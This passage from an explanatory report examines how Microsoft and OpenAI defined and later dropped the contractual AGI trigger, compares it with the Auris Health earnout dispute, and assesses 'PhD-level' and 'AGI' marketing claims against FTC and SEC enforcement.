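Those objections would have embarrassed Microsoft, though, because its investment was valuable only if OpenAI eventually made a lot of money, and its lawyers would have been arguing that OpenAI might not. OpenAI had no such conflict. The forecasts it showed new investors could also have served as evidence of sufficient AGI, so it had two reasons to make them optimistic.

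### Did the profit test replace the board's power?

The reports disagree on how the two determinations fitted together. The Information wrote in December 2024 that AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had systems able to generate the profits, which, read literally, makes profit a condition of any declaration. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* similarly describes the profit target as an addition to the charter's definition. It also cites one of The Information's sources as saying that Microsoft would have access to whatever OpenAI developed by 2030, with or without AGI. If both points are right, an AGI declaration by the board posed little risk to Microsoft.

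Wired described the board's declaration as a separate power, and according to The Information's own mid-2025 report, the only risk to Microsoft's access was a cutoff by the board. The companies' behaviour fits these later accounts better. In 2025 Microsoft was using its influence over OpenAI's restructuring to get the clause removed. It would have had much less reason to do so if the clause could not take effect until OpenAI could expect to earn $100 billion, or if Microsoft kept its access either way. This evidence is indirect, because Microsoft may have wanted to remove even a small risk or to reassure its shareholders.

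### What a profit test measures

A profit test is easier to audit than a declaration of AGI. Competent accountants follow published rules, so they should reach similar profit figures from the same records, and an outside auditor checks the books. AI researchers may disagree completely about whether a given model is AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI also had little need to agree on what intelligence is, because each cared mainly about the money.

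The test Microsoft and OpenAI chose gave up some of this advantage because it depended on the ability to earn profit. Suppose OpenAI had a model that made $4 billion in profit a year. An auditor could confirm the $4 billion, but could not confirm from the books that the model could earn $100 billion. That would depend on whether customers kept paying for 25 years, or whether sales grew quickly enough to get there sooner. A test of profit already received would have avoided this problem, but its result would have come much later.

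Even a perfect audit would provide little evidence of general intelligence. Microsoft has earned far more than $100 billion from Windows and Office, and nobody thinks either is AGI. A system that can only design profitable drugs could also pass.

A general system could also fail to produce the required earnings. If several companies had equally capable models, competition would push prices down towards the cost of running them, and most of the benefit would go to customers. The Decoder's article on the definition noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. OpenAI might therefore have built a system that met the charter's definition years before it could show those earnings. Someone who used this contract to decide when to prepare for AGI would then have been late, even if both companies had reported everything honestly.

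Profit also depends on decisions unrelated to AI ability. OpenAI could improve its profit forecast by raising prices or cutting research, and cutting research would probably delay the technology the test was supposed to detect. Goodhart's law therefore applies here too, even though profit is well audited.

### The bar on Microsoft's own AGI

The clause was more threatening because a declaration by OpenAI's board could have cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's newest technology, and Microsoft did not have permission to develop an equivalent. The October 2025 agreement allows Microsoft to develop AGI independently, which The Decoder calls a significant shift from the earlier agreements.

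Microsoft had already made itself dependent on OpenAI in other ways. Nadella testified that Microsoft was outsourcing much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. He called the investment a "one-way door", because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest the further $10 billion, he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. Microsoft had supplied the operating system for IBM's 1981 personal computer and later became the more powerful company.

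The bar gave Microsoft another reason to prefer a demanding definition of AGI. Under a loose one, OpenAI could leave earlier, and Microsoft's own research would run into the bar sooner. OpenAI benefited from a loose definition in both ways, although it might have regretted one if a competitor had then claimed to have reached AGI first.

### The "Five Levels" paper

The clause may also have affected what OpenAI was willing to publish. Wired reported in 2025 that the company had held back a paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which set out a scale for classifying AI systems. According to people familiar with the matter, the Microsoft deal was one of the reasons. OpenAI replied that the document was not a scientific research paper.

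The sources' account is plausible because OpenAI had more freedom without a published scale. If it had placed its best model on the second of five levels and its board had declared AGI six months later, Microsoft's lawyers would have asked what had changed and could have cited the scale as evidence of bad faith. A scale that put current models near the top would have alarmed Microsoft in the middle of a negotiation.

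OpenAI's reply is compatible with this. It describes what the document was but does not explain why the document stayed private, and a document that falls short of a scientific paper can still be awkward for a company's lawyers. The reply does make a more ordinary explanation credible, since companies often abandon drafts because colleagues think they are not good enough.

If the anonymous sources are right, the Microsoft contract discouraged OpenAI from publishing a paper with a scale that outsiders could have used to check a later declaration of AGI. The sources named the deal as one reason among others, and insiders may know about one discussion but not the decision that followed. Their account does not establish that OpenAI would have published the paper without the contract. Nor is it evidence that OpenAI was hiding AGI, because the paper proposed a way to classify systems and did not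 report a result from one.

### The standoff of 2025

By mid-2025, each company could block something the other wanted. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for its plan to restructure its for-profit arm, which was partly meant to prepare for a possible stock market listing. The Decoder reported that Microsoft was withholding approval and wanted the AGI clause removed. It also mentioned rumours that OpenAI was considering a legal complaint about anti-competitive behaviour.

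Microsoft's veto over the restructuring was probably more powerful than OpenAI's threat to declare AGI, at least while OpenAI needed the restructuring to raise money. Microsoft could use its veto just by waiting, whereas OpenAI's threat depended on a judgment about its technology that a court might reject. But Microsoft could not wait forever, because its access to that technology would end in 2030 and each better model made a declaration easier to defend.

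OpenAI's board never used its power to declare AGI. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI's restructuring could go ahead and that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration.

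## The expert panel and the removal of the AGI clause, October 2025 to April 2026

The agreement of October 28, 2025 still let OpenAI declare AGI, but Microsoft would keep receiving its share of OpenAI's revenue until an independent expert panel verified the declaration. It also reduced what Microsoft would lose if the panel verified it. Microsoft had negotiated from a strong position. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, a news analysis of the deal, OpenAI could have lost as much as $10 billion if it had not completed its restructuring by the end of the year.

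### What still depended on AGI

Before October, a declaration of AGI could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's newest technology. Under the new terms, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. The companies did not define the "appropriate safety guardrails" that would apply to those later models, so OpenAI might still have found grounds to withhold one it considered dangerous.

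Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research were less secure, because they lasted only until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI defined research as the confidential methods it used to develop its models, along with models meant only for internal use. Research did not include the other models' designs, their weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) or the code for running them, and Microsoft would keep its rights to all of these.

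Suppose the panel had verified AGI on January 1, 2028. Microsoft could have kept selling Copilot with OpenAI's models for five more years, but it would have lost three years of access to new research methods and to models that OpenAI kept for itself. That loss could have been serious, because a developer's best model may be unreleased, like the internal model OpenAI credited with the Navier–Stokes proof. Microsoft would also have lost its revenue share and its exclusive rights, including the rule that other companies' software could use OpenAI's models only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

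### The panel as a check

OpenAI and Microsoft never disclosed who would sit on the panel, who would appoint its members, what test they would apply or how certain they would have to be. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, a news report from the time, noted that the members and selection method were missing. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* added that Altman and Nadella had appeared on a podcast together without offering a shared definition or timeline. The companies later referred to a definition in the contract, but outsiders could not tell whether it was the charter's, the earlier profit test or something new.

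These details could easily have decided the outcome. A panel whose members each saw a 60 percent chance that a system met the definition would have verified the declaration if the contract asked whether AGI was more likely than not, but rejected it if the contract required 75 percent confidence. The method of appointment matters just as much. In commercial arbitration, each side often picks one arbitrator, and those two choose a third, who casts the deciding vote when they disagree. If OpenAI and Microsoft had used that method, the verdict might have depended on one person's idea of AGI. A neutral third member would have been hard to find, since many of the people best able to judge an advanced AI system have worked for a developer or own shares in one.

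Even with these gaps, the panel was a better check on inflated claims than the arrangement it replaced. A judge reviewing a declaration by OpenAI's board would have concentrated on whether the directors sincerely believed it, while the panel would presumably have asked whether it was true. The panel could therefore have caught an honest mistake, such as a team misreading its own test results, as well as a declaration made mainly to stop paying Microsoft. The prospect of a rejection might also have discouraged OpenAI from making an inflated declaration.

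The panel could act only if OpenAI declared AGI, because the published terms gave neither Microsoft nor the panel a way to start a review. OpenAI had a strong financial reason to declare, but it also had reasons to wait. A declaration would have lifted the limits on how much computing power Microsoft could use to build its own AGI with OpenAI's technology. OpenAI might also have feared that the panel would reject its declaration, or that regulators would take notice.

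Microsoft was the outside company most likely to notice an undeclared AGI, because its research rights covered OpenAI's internal models. But it had little reason to report one, because verification would have ended both those rights and its revenue share.

The panel issued no known verdict, and OpenAI made no formal declaration for it to review. This is weak evidence about OpenAI's systems in those six months, because the panel would also have issued no verdict if OpenAI had built AGI and not declared it.

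### "Unchanged" in February, removed in April

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced a funding round that included $50 billion from Amazon, Microsoft's largest rival in cloud computing. In a joint statement that day, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed, and that their agreements had always allowed for partnerships like the one with Amazon (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft privately discussed suing over whether the Amazon deal broke its contract with OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Zhang.

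Microsoft did not sue. Instead, the companies amended their agreement on April 27, two months after calling it unchanged.

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's revenue share payments to OpenAI | In force | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
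| Where OpenAI could sell access to its models for other companies' software | Azure only, until AGI | Any cloud provider |

OpenAI (2026) did not mention AGI or the panel in its announcement. Willison, The Verge and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, took the phrase "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in force. Strictly, the phrase covers only the payments, and the companies did not say whether Microsoft's research rights could still end early. But Brockman said in September that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger attached, which makes the broader reading much more likely.

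The new payment terms favour Microsoft if the panel would have verified AGI early, and favour OpenAI if it would have done so late or never. GeekWire noted that The Information put the cap on payments at $38 billion. Paying 20 percent of its revenue, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI's revenue in the four years after the amendment is $30 billion, $60 billion, $100 billion and $150 billion. If the panel had verified AGI after two years, Microsoft would have earned $18 billion under the October terms, compared with $38 billion under the April terms. If the panel had verified nothing in those four years, Microsoft would have earned $68 billion under the October terms and $38 billion under the April terms.

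The companies negotiated all the terms together, and OpenAI may have given up the chance to stop paying because it cared more about being able to sell through Amazon. The concession therefore doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI did not expect an early verdict.

Foley's colleagues at the research firm Directions on Microsoft focused on the cloud business. David Berry thought that Microsoft could now choose the best models from several developers, while OpenAI would have to be the best to attract cloud providers. He also thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI as it worked more with Anthropic, a rival developer. Wes Miller suggested that the amendment might distract regulators who worried about Microsoft locking in its customers, and that both companies were admitting they no longer clearly led the field. Foley wrote that the deal seemed to approve what OpenAI was already doing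 through its agreements with Amazon and Google.

Both companies also avoided a future argument about what AGI means. But outsiders lost the panel, which had been a formal obstacle to OpenAI declaring AGI prematurely, and nothing public replaced it.

### What released Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon owed OpenAI the last $35 billion only if OpenAI listed on the stock market or the redacted "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred. Amazon had paid it all by the end of July 2026, although OpenAI had not listed. Someone who had read that the redacted event was AGI might reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had secretly reached AGI.

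That conclusion would have been wrong, because the two conditions determined when Amazon had to pay, and it was free to pay sooner. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes Amazon's quarterly report, in which the company said it could buy any or all of the remaining shares "in our sole discretion".

PYMNTS reported that Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after June 30, without giving a reason. The best available explanation is still that Amazon committed the money once the April amendment had ended Microsoft's near-exclusive control over OpenAI's cloud business. This comes from Zhang's account, which draws on unnamed people familiar with the deal, and it fits the filing and the dates. Amazon may also have hurried because of the type of stock it would get. According to GeekWire, it would receive preferred stock if it bought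 before a listing and common stock if it bought afterwards. Preferred shareholders usually get paid first if a company fails.

The redacted milestone may or may not have been AGI. The Information based its original report on three people who had communicated with OpenAI executives, but the companies were still negotiating and could have changed the condition before signing. In April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) referred to a "technological milestone", which could mean AGI or something much narrower. Altman's comment to CNBC about new deals suggested that the milestone was not AGI.

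The $35 billion was also less certain than headlines about a $50 billion investment implied. Amazon's obligation would have expired at the end of 2028 if neither event had occurred, or earlier if the two companies had terminated a separate, unpublished collaboration agreement. The companies also redacted other events that could have cancelled the obligation.

### Auris Health: a milestone dispute that went to trial

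Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon settled their differences in private, but a dispute over surgical robots went to trial. The evidence from that trial shows in detail how a company can avoid a milestone that would cost it money. The account below follows the Delaware Supreme Court's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026).

In February 2019, Johnson & Johnson (J&J) agreed to buy Auris Health, which made surgical robots. J&J would pay $3.4 billion upfront and up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached ten milestones by set dates. Two milestones were sales targets, and eight were clearances from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The largest clearance payment was $400 million, due if the FDA cleared Auris's iPlatform robot for two kinds of abdominal surgery by the end of 2021.

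J&J would control the work after the purchase and would owe the money if the work succeeded, so Auris's shareholders had to worry that it would let the milestones slip. Their agreement required J&J to put as much effort into the robots as it usually put into its own priority devices, and barred it from considering the cost of the milestone payments in its business decisions. OpenAI, by contrast, would have gained from a verified milestone under the October agreement, so the main danger was a premature declaration.

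Within days of completing the purchase, J&J tested iPlatform against Verb, a robot it was already developing. Surgeons tried both machines on seven procedures, including some much harder than the first milestone required, and more than 80 Auris employees had to leave their planned work to prepare. iPlatform won. J&J then merged the two projects, although it forecast that this would cause a year's delay. When J&J's chief executive asked why the combined project was worth less than the two separate ones, the chief financial officer replied that the value improved once he considered what would happen to the "contingent payment", meaning that J&J would probably not have to make it.

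In April 2020, J&J valued all the milestones at zero in its accounts and recorded a gain of about $983.6 million. Two months later, it stopped rewarding employees for reaching them. It shelved iPlatform by the end of 2021 and paid none of the $2.35 billion.

Before the deal, J&J's chief executive had also told Auris that a $100 million milestone payment for a lung treatment was almost certain. J&J already knew that a patient in a related study had died and that the FDA was investigating, but it did not tell Auris until after the purchase. The courts found this to be fraud.

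The former shareholders sued in October 2020. A trial judge awarded them more than $1 billion in 2024, and in January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the ruling. It reversed the part about the $400 million milestone because the contract required a "510(k)" clearance, which is for devices similar to ones already on the market. The FDA had decided that iPlatform first needed a different review for new kinds of device. The court held that the two sides could have foreseen this and written a term to cover it. In *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*, Holmes, Halper and colleagues (2026) advise companies to include alternative routes to approval when they define milestones. The final judgment came to about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the shareholders' law firm.

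The Auris milestones were far clearer than AGI because "clearance" had a settled meaning and a government agency decided whether each robot received it. Even so, the shareholders waited more than five years for a final judgment. The two sides produced over 1.5 million documents and spent 78 days questioning witnesses before the trial. The chief financial officer's remark was in J&J's internal communications, which an expert panel that only reviewed declarations would not have examined.

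J&J's contract required it to try to reach the milestones, so the shareholders could sue when it missed them. The published terms of the October 2025 agreement did not require OpenAI to test its models for AGI or to declare it. A court would have had little basis for penalizing OpenAI if it had avoided finding out whether its models were AGI.

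## "PhD-level" and "AGI" as product claims, and what the law does about them

The Auris shareholders could sue because their contract named the milestones. Someone who buys a chatbot subscription, or shares in the company that sells it, can usually rely only on the company's own descriptions. "PhD-level" and "AGI" have been two of the most prominent since 2024. "PhD-level" grew out of a science test with published human scores, so readers can trace how far the claim moved from the evidence.

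### A test written by experts

In November 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The name stands for "graduate-level Google-proof Q&A", meaning that a web search is not enough to find the answers. Rein's team wanted to study how people could supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves, so they needed questions that experts could answer but other clever people could not.

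Someone who held a PhD or was working towards one wrote each four-option question and explained the answer. A second expert in the same field tried it and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a third expert tried the new version. Then three people with similar training in other fields attempted it. They could search the web freely but not ask an AI model, and typically spent half an hour or more on each question.

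The experts scored 65 percent, or 74 percent once the researchers discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognized afterwards. The people from other fields scored 34 percent, and random guessing would give 25 percent. If each person either knows an answer or guesses at random, and *k* is the share they know, the expected score is *k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*). Under that assumption, the experts knew about 53 percent of the answers and the people from other fields knew about 12 percent.

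### From a score to an expert

In June 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that its next generation of models would have "PhD intelligence for specific tasks". Three months later, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the 198 hardest and most reliable GPQA questions. They scored about 70 percent and o1 scored about 78 percent. OpenAI said this meant that o1 was better at some of the problems that a PhD holder should be able to solve, not that it was more capable than a PhD holder in all respects.

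That was a fair account of the result, which covered only answering questions in three sciences, but later claims omitted those limits. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman described the model as "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need, on demand", according to PBS. Fox Business' *OpenAI GPT‑5 is here* quotes another version, in which the customer gets a team of such experts "in your pocket".

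According to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, Altman also told reporters that GPT-3 had felt like a high school student and GPT-4 like a college student. Murati had earlier compared the same two models to a toddler and a smart high school student. Altman placed both models several years higher than Murati had, though the models had not changed, which suggests that the comparisons were not based on any standard.

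In March 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI planned to charge $20,000 a month for agents capable of PhD-level research, compared with $2,000 for agents that did well-paid office work. The higher price comes to $240,000 a year, far more than most universities pay a researcher who has just finished a PhD. Five months later, OpenAI was using the same label for GPT-5, which people could try for free. A customer cannot tell from the phrase "PhD-level" alone whether a product is an agent that carries out a research project or a chatbot that answers questions.

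OpenAI did have evidence for GPT-5's abilities. The strongest version scored 88.4 percent on the harder GPQA questions without tools. Fortune (2025) also reported OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 beat the company's earlier models on tasks from more than 40 occupations, including law and engineering. OpenAI's launch material said that GPT-5 matched or beat human experts in roughly half of cases. This is impressive, but two equally good experts would each match or beat the other more than half the time, since ties count for both. By OpenAI's own measure, then, GPT-5 was a little below the experts in these occupations. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that some of the launch graphs were misleading, so the figures also needed checking.

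### Was the phrase "nonsense"?

At a summit in September 2025, Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis called talk of PhD-level intelligence "nonsense", as Tangermann reports in *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*. Hassabis accepted that the models had some PhD-level abilities, but said they did not have them in every area and could still fail at school mathematics if a question was worded awkwardly. He also said that they could not keep learning after training, and that AGI was five to ten years away, according to Windows Central's *Google DeepMind CEO dismisses claims of PhD-level AI as "nonsense"*. Tangermann's headline goes further than Hassabis's argument by accusing OpenAI of lying.

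Hassabis sells a rival model, Gemini, so he gains if customers doubt OpenAI's. The same is true of PJ Hagerty of IBM, who answered Altman's claim with "It does not" in IBM's *GPT-5 wants to be your coder, tutor and thought partner*. Still, readers could check Hassabis's point about simple mistakes without trusting a competitor, by typing in a few questions.

The best defence of "PhD-level" starts with breadth. Highly trained people scored 34 percent on GPQA questions outside their own fields, so a model that scores 88 percent in all three of the test's sciences is broader than any of them. Someone who wants a question answered may reasonably care more about the quality of the answer than about whether the model could run a laboratory. The phrase may have been too generous to GPT-5, but it would understate the ability of the internal OpenAI model behind the 2026 Navier–Stokes proof, a result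 far beyond what any university asks of a doctoral student.

This defence works well for the claim about answering questions but much less well for the word "expert". Universities award a PhD for original research, which means choosing a problem, working on it for years and noticing when the approach is wrong. GPQA tests none of that. Experts can also say when they are unsure, but a customer cannot tell from a score of 88 percent which answers are in the other 12 percent. OpenAI could have said that GPT-5 answered difficult science questions better than many specialists, which was true and would also have been good publicity.

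### Executives on AGI

The "PhD-level" claim was at least based on a number at first. Executives have no common test for AGI, and they define it differently on different occasions.

Huang is the clearest example. According to Find Way's blog post *Jensen Huang's definition of AGI* (2026), he told a New York Times event in 2023 that AGI was software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, and that he expected it within five years. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman offered him a different definition: an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." According to *From Jensen Huang*, a set of notes on the interview, when asked whether an AI could run such a company, he said it was possible, because "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever."

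On Huang's reading, the company can collapse soon afterwards. TechSpot called this a momentary commercial threshold rather than a lasting human-level mind. The threshold also depends on investors' mood, since the same AI could produce a billion-dollar company during a boom and a ten-million-dollar one during a slump. Huang claimed only that an AI could build a billion-dollar company, and he didn't name one that had. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, noted that recent research papers contradicted his claim and proposed other ways to measure AGI.

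In September, Huang announced that AGI "has arrived", this time crediting Astra, although his claim in March implied that it had arrived already. He made the announcement in a post on X that also mentioned the Nvidia hardware behind Astra, according to Kanchwala in *'AGI Has Arrived'*. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with another 400,000 on the way. Nvidia earns money when developers believe that more chips lead to more intelligence, so Huang's interest is unusually easy to see here.

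Altman's statements are harder to reconcile. In January 2025, he said that AGI had "become a very sloppy term" and that for any of OpenAI's five levels of progress, some people would call it AGI. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports this under the headline claim that an OpenAI model had passed the AGI threshold, apparently based on a test with "AGI" in its name. Later that month, after rumours spread that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, Altman told people to lower their expectations, according to *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025).

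In August 2025, Sam Altman presented GPT-5 as a significant step towards AGI and, within days, told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI* (2025). Windows Central reports that late in 2025 he suggested on a podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by". By July 2026, he again described AGI as still to come, saying that it was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to a Chinese report by Long Yue (龙玥), *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. Then, a few days before the Astra launch, he reportedly called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term". The source for that remark is Hermes (2026), *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*, a blog post that cites the Guardian and is weaker evidence than the other sources.

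Altman had reasons both to talk up AGI and to play it down. Fortune (2025) points out that talk of AGI had helped OpenAI raise billions of dollars, and that Altman's retreat from the word could be either a marketing move or a response to the market. Until April 2026, the word also had consequences under the Microsoft contract. The dates only partly support the idea that Altman avoided the term while it carried a contractual risk and that OpenAI embraced it afterwards. The "whooshed by" remark came while the expert panel still had a role, and the "irrelevant marketing term" remark came after that role had ended.

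Reporters interpreted OpenAI's claims at Brockman's Astra briefing differently. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the company considered Astra the likely start of AGI. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reported that the company was not officially calling Astra AGI and that Brockman had given a personal view. Brockman's wording supports both readings. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), he said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun, and that AGI had come in bits and pieces where he had once expected one big moment. Forlini recalled OpenAI's old definition of AGI as covering *all* economically valuable work, while Franzen quoted the charter's wording, "most".

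Executives who deny that AGI is here also have commercial interests. Fortune (2026) reported that at the Davos meeting in January 2026, Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said large language models would never achieve humanlike intelligence. LeCun had recently left Meta to found a company that builds a different kind of AI. Investors who agree with him are more likely to fund his company, though that does not make him wrong.

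Some early claims of AGI came without a product launch. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do many things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that they treat generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. Joscha Bach, another researcher whom Musser interviewed, has a stricter definition that even Astra does not meet. He thinks a truly intelligent system should learn and reason better than people while reading far less.

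### The move to "superintelligence"

While executives disagreed about AGI, several companies adopted a grander term, "superintelligence." Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025, and Microsoft formed a superintelligence team that November. Cheeky Pint (2026) titled an October 2026 interview with Altman *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*.

Superintelligence originally meant the stage after AGI, at which machines surpass people. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. A developer can benefit from this confusion by treating AGI as more or less achieved, which makes its current product sound historic, while still asking investors to fund the next stage.

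On the podcast where he said AGI might have whooshed by, Altman proposed defining superintelligence as a system that could do a better job as president, head of a major company or director of a large laboratory than any person, even one using AI. This is clearer than most definitions of AGI, but nobody is likely to make an AI system president to test it. In practice, people would have to rely on easier tests, and they would again disagree about what those tests show.

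### Puffery and checkable claims

American law allows puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it as fact. A café may advertise the best coffee in the world, but it can be held liable for falsely advertising coffee with half the caffeine, because a laboratory can test that claim.

OpenAI's claims at the Astra launch ranged from puffery to checkable fact. "Welcome to the AGI era" is almost pure puffery, since Brockman gave no definition that could make it false. According to Franzen, OpenAI's launch materials called Astra "the world's best computer use model". That is closer to a factual claim, because people can rank models on computer tasks, though a court might still regard it as ordinary boasting. Forlini reports that OpenAI gave Astra a score of 100 percent on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, and its predecessor 78.5 percent, figures that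 are either right or wrong. A company therefore faces the most legal risk when its claims are informative, and very little when they are as grand and undefined as the AGI slogan.

A company can turn a boast into a promise by attaching something specific to it. In the 1890s, the company that made the Carbolic Smoke Ball, a supposed flu remedy, advertised a £100 reward for anyone who used it as directed and still caught the flu. The advertisement said the company had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show it was serious. When Louisa Carlill caught the flu and claimed the reward, the company argued that the advertisement was a mere puff. The English Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because of the deposit, and the company had to pay.

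"PhD-level expert" lies somewhere between sales talk and a factual claim. Altman often softened it to an impression with "feels like", and "in anything" is an obvious exaggeration. But a PhD is a real qualification, and a customer might well rely on the comparison when asking about a medicine or a contract. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. OpenAI could point to its GPQA scores and its comparison with experts. These would probably support a claim about difficult science questions, but they would not support a claim to expertise "in anything".

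### What regulators have punished

Since 2024, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment, have brought several cases over exaggerated AI claims. Four settled cases show the usual pattern.

| Company | Agency and date | Claim | What the agency found or alleged | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | SEC, March 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It did not have the AI abilities it described | $225,000 |
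| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | SEC, March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 |
| DoNotPay, a legal service | FTC, final order February 2025 | It sold "the world's first robot lawyer" | It had not tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's | $193,000 |
| Workado, a software company | FTC, final order August 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text was 98 percent accurate | On general text, it was 53 percent accurate | None |

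The two investment advisers settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Their cases were fairly simple because each had made a false claim about its business.

The closest comparison to "PhD-level" is DoNotPay's "robot lawyer". The FTC treated the phrase as a claim that the service performed as well as a human lawyer, rather than as a slogan, and objected that DoNotPay had neither tested this nor employed lawyers to check the output. The order bars the company from making such a claim again without evidence. OpenAI is in a stronger position because it did compare its models with experts, but a smaller developer that copied the "PhD-level" label without running tests would look a lot like DoNotPay.

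Workado's mistake resembles the step from GPQA to "an expert in anything", because both turned a good result on one kind of material into a claim about every kind. According to the FTC, the company had built its detector to classify academic writing and then advertised the accuracy for text in general. An accuracy of 53 percent is barely better than tossing a coin when there are only two possible answers.

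These penalties are too small to deter a large company. Suppose a false claim has a 60 percent chance of being believed and would then bring in $5 million of sales. The expected gain is $3 million, far more than a $193,000 penalty, even if the company were certain to be caught. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, which helps explain why Workado paid nothing, but breaking an FTC order costs more than $50,000 per violation. Bad publicity may matter more than the penalty, particularly for a company whose customers need to trust its answers.

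Lying to investors can bring criminal charges. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $40 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Nate was a private company, so founders can face these charges even if their companies are not publicly traded. But prosecutors have to prove that a founder meant to deceive, which is much easier when the claim is about an automation rate than when it is a belief about AGI.

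### What changes with a stock-market filing

A company selling shares to the American public must file a registration statement describing its business, finances and risks. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought those shares can sue if the statement contains a falsehood that mattered to their decision. They do not have to prove intent to deceive, and the company has almost no defence if the claim was false. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated carefully, so their lawyers, as well as the company's, have a reason to remove claims they cannot support.

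The sums are also much larger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company sells $10 billion of shares and a false claim in the filing raises $200 million of that. If exposure of the claim cuts the share price by 30 percent, investors could seek up to $3 billion in damages. At that amount, even a 10 percent chance of exposure makes the expected cost $300 million, so the false claim loses money on average. If the penalty were the size of DoNotPay's, the same claim would be profitable even if exposure were certain.

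Calling something an opinion gives only partial protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can be misleading if the speaker does not hold it, or if the company omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. Brockman could tell reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI without elaborating. If OpenAI put the same belief in a registration statement, it would have to consider whether investors also needed to know which definition he was using and which internal test results conflicted with it. Predictions such as "AGI is very close" are also riskier in a registration statement for an initial public offering, because the legal protection Congress gave to listed companies' forecasts in 1995 does not cover those offerings.

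Executives cannot safely say one thing in a filing and another in interviews. *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders in August 2004, just before the company's shares went on sale. US rules restrict promotion in that period, so Google added the whole interview to its registration statement, which made the founders' remarks subject to the same liability as the company's accounts.

Listed companies still exaggerate what their AI can do. In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, whose voice system took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said in its filings and elsewhere that the system eliminated human order-taking, but the vast majority of orders needed human help. The SEC did not fine the company. Filing rules make a false claim riskier for the company, but someone still has to discover that it is false and have a reason to pursue it.

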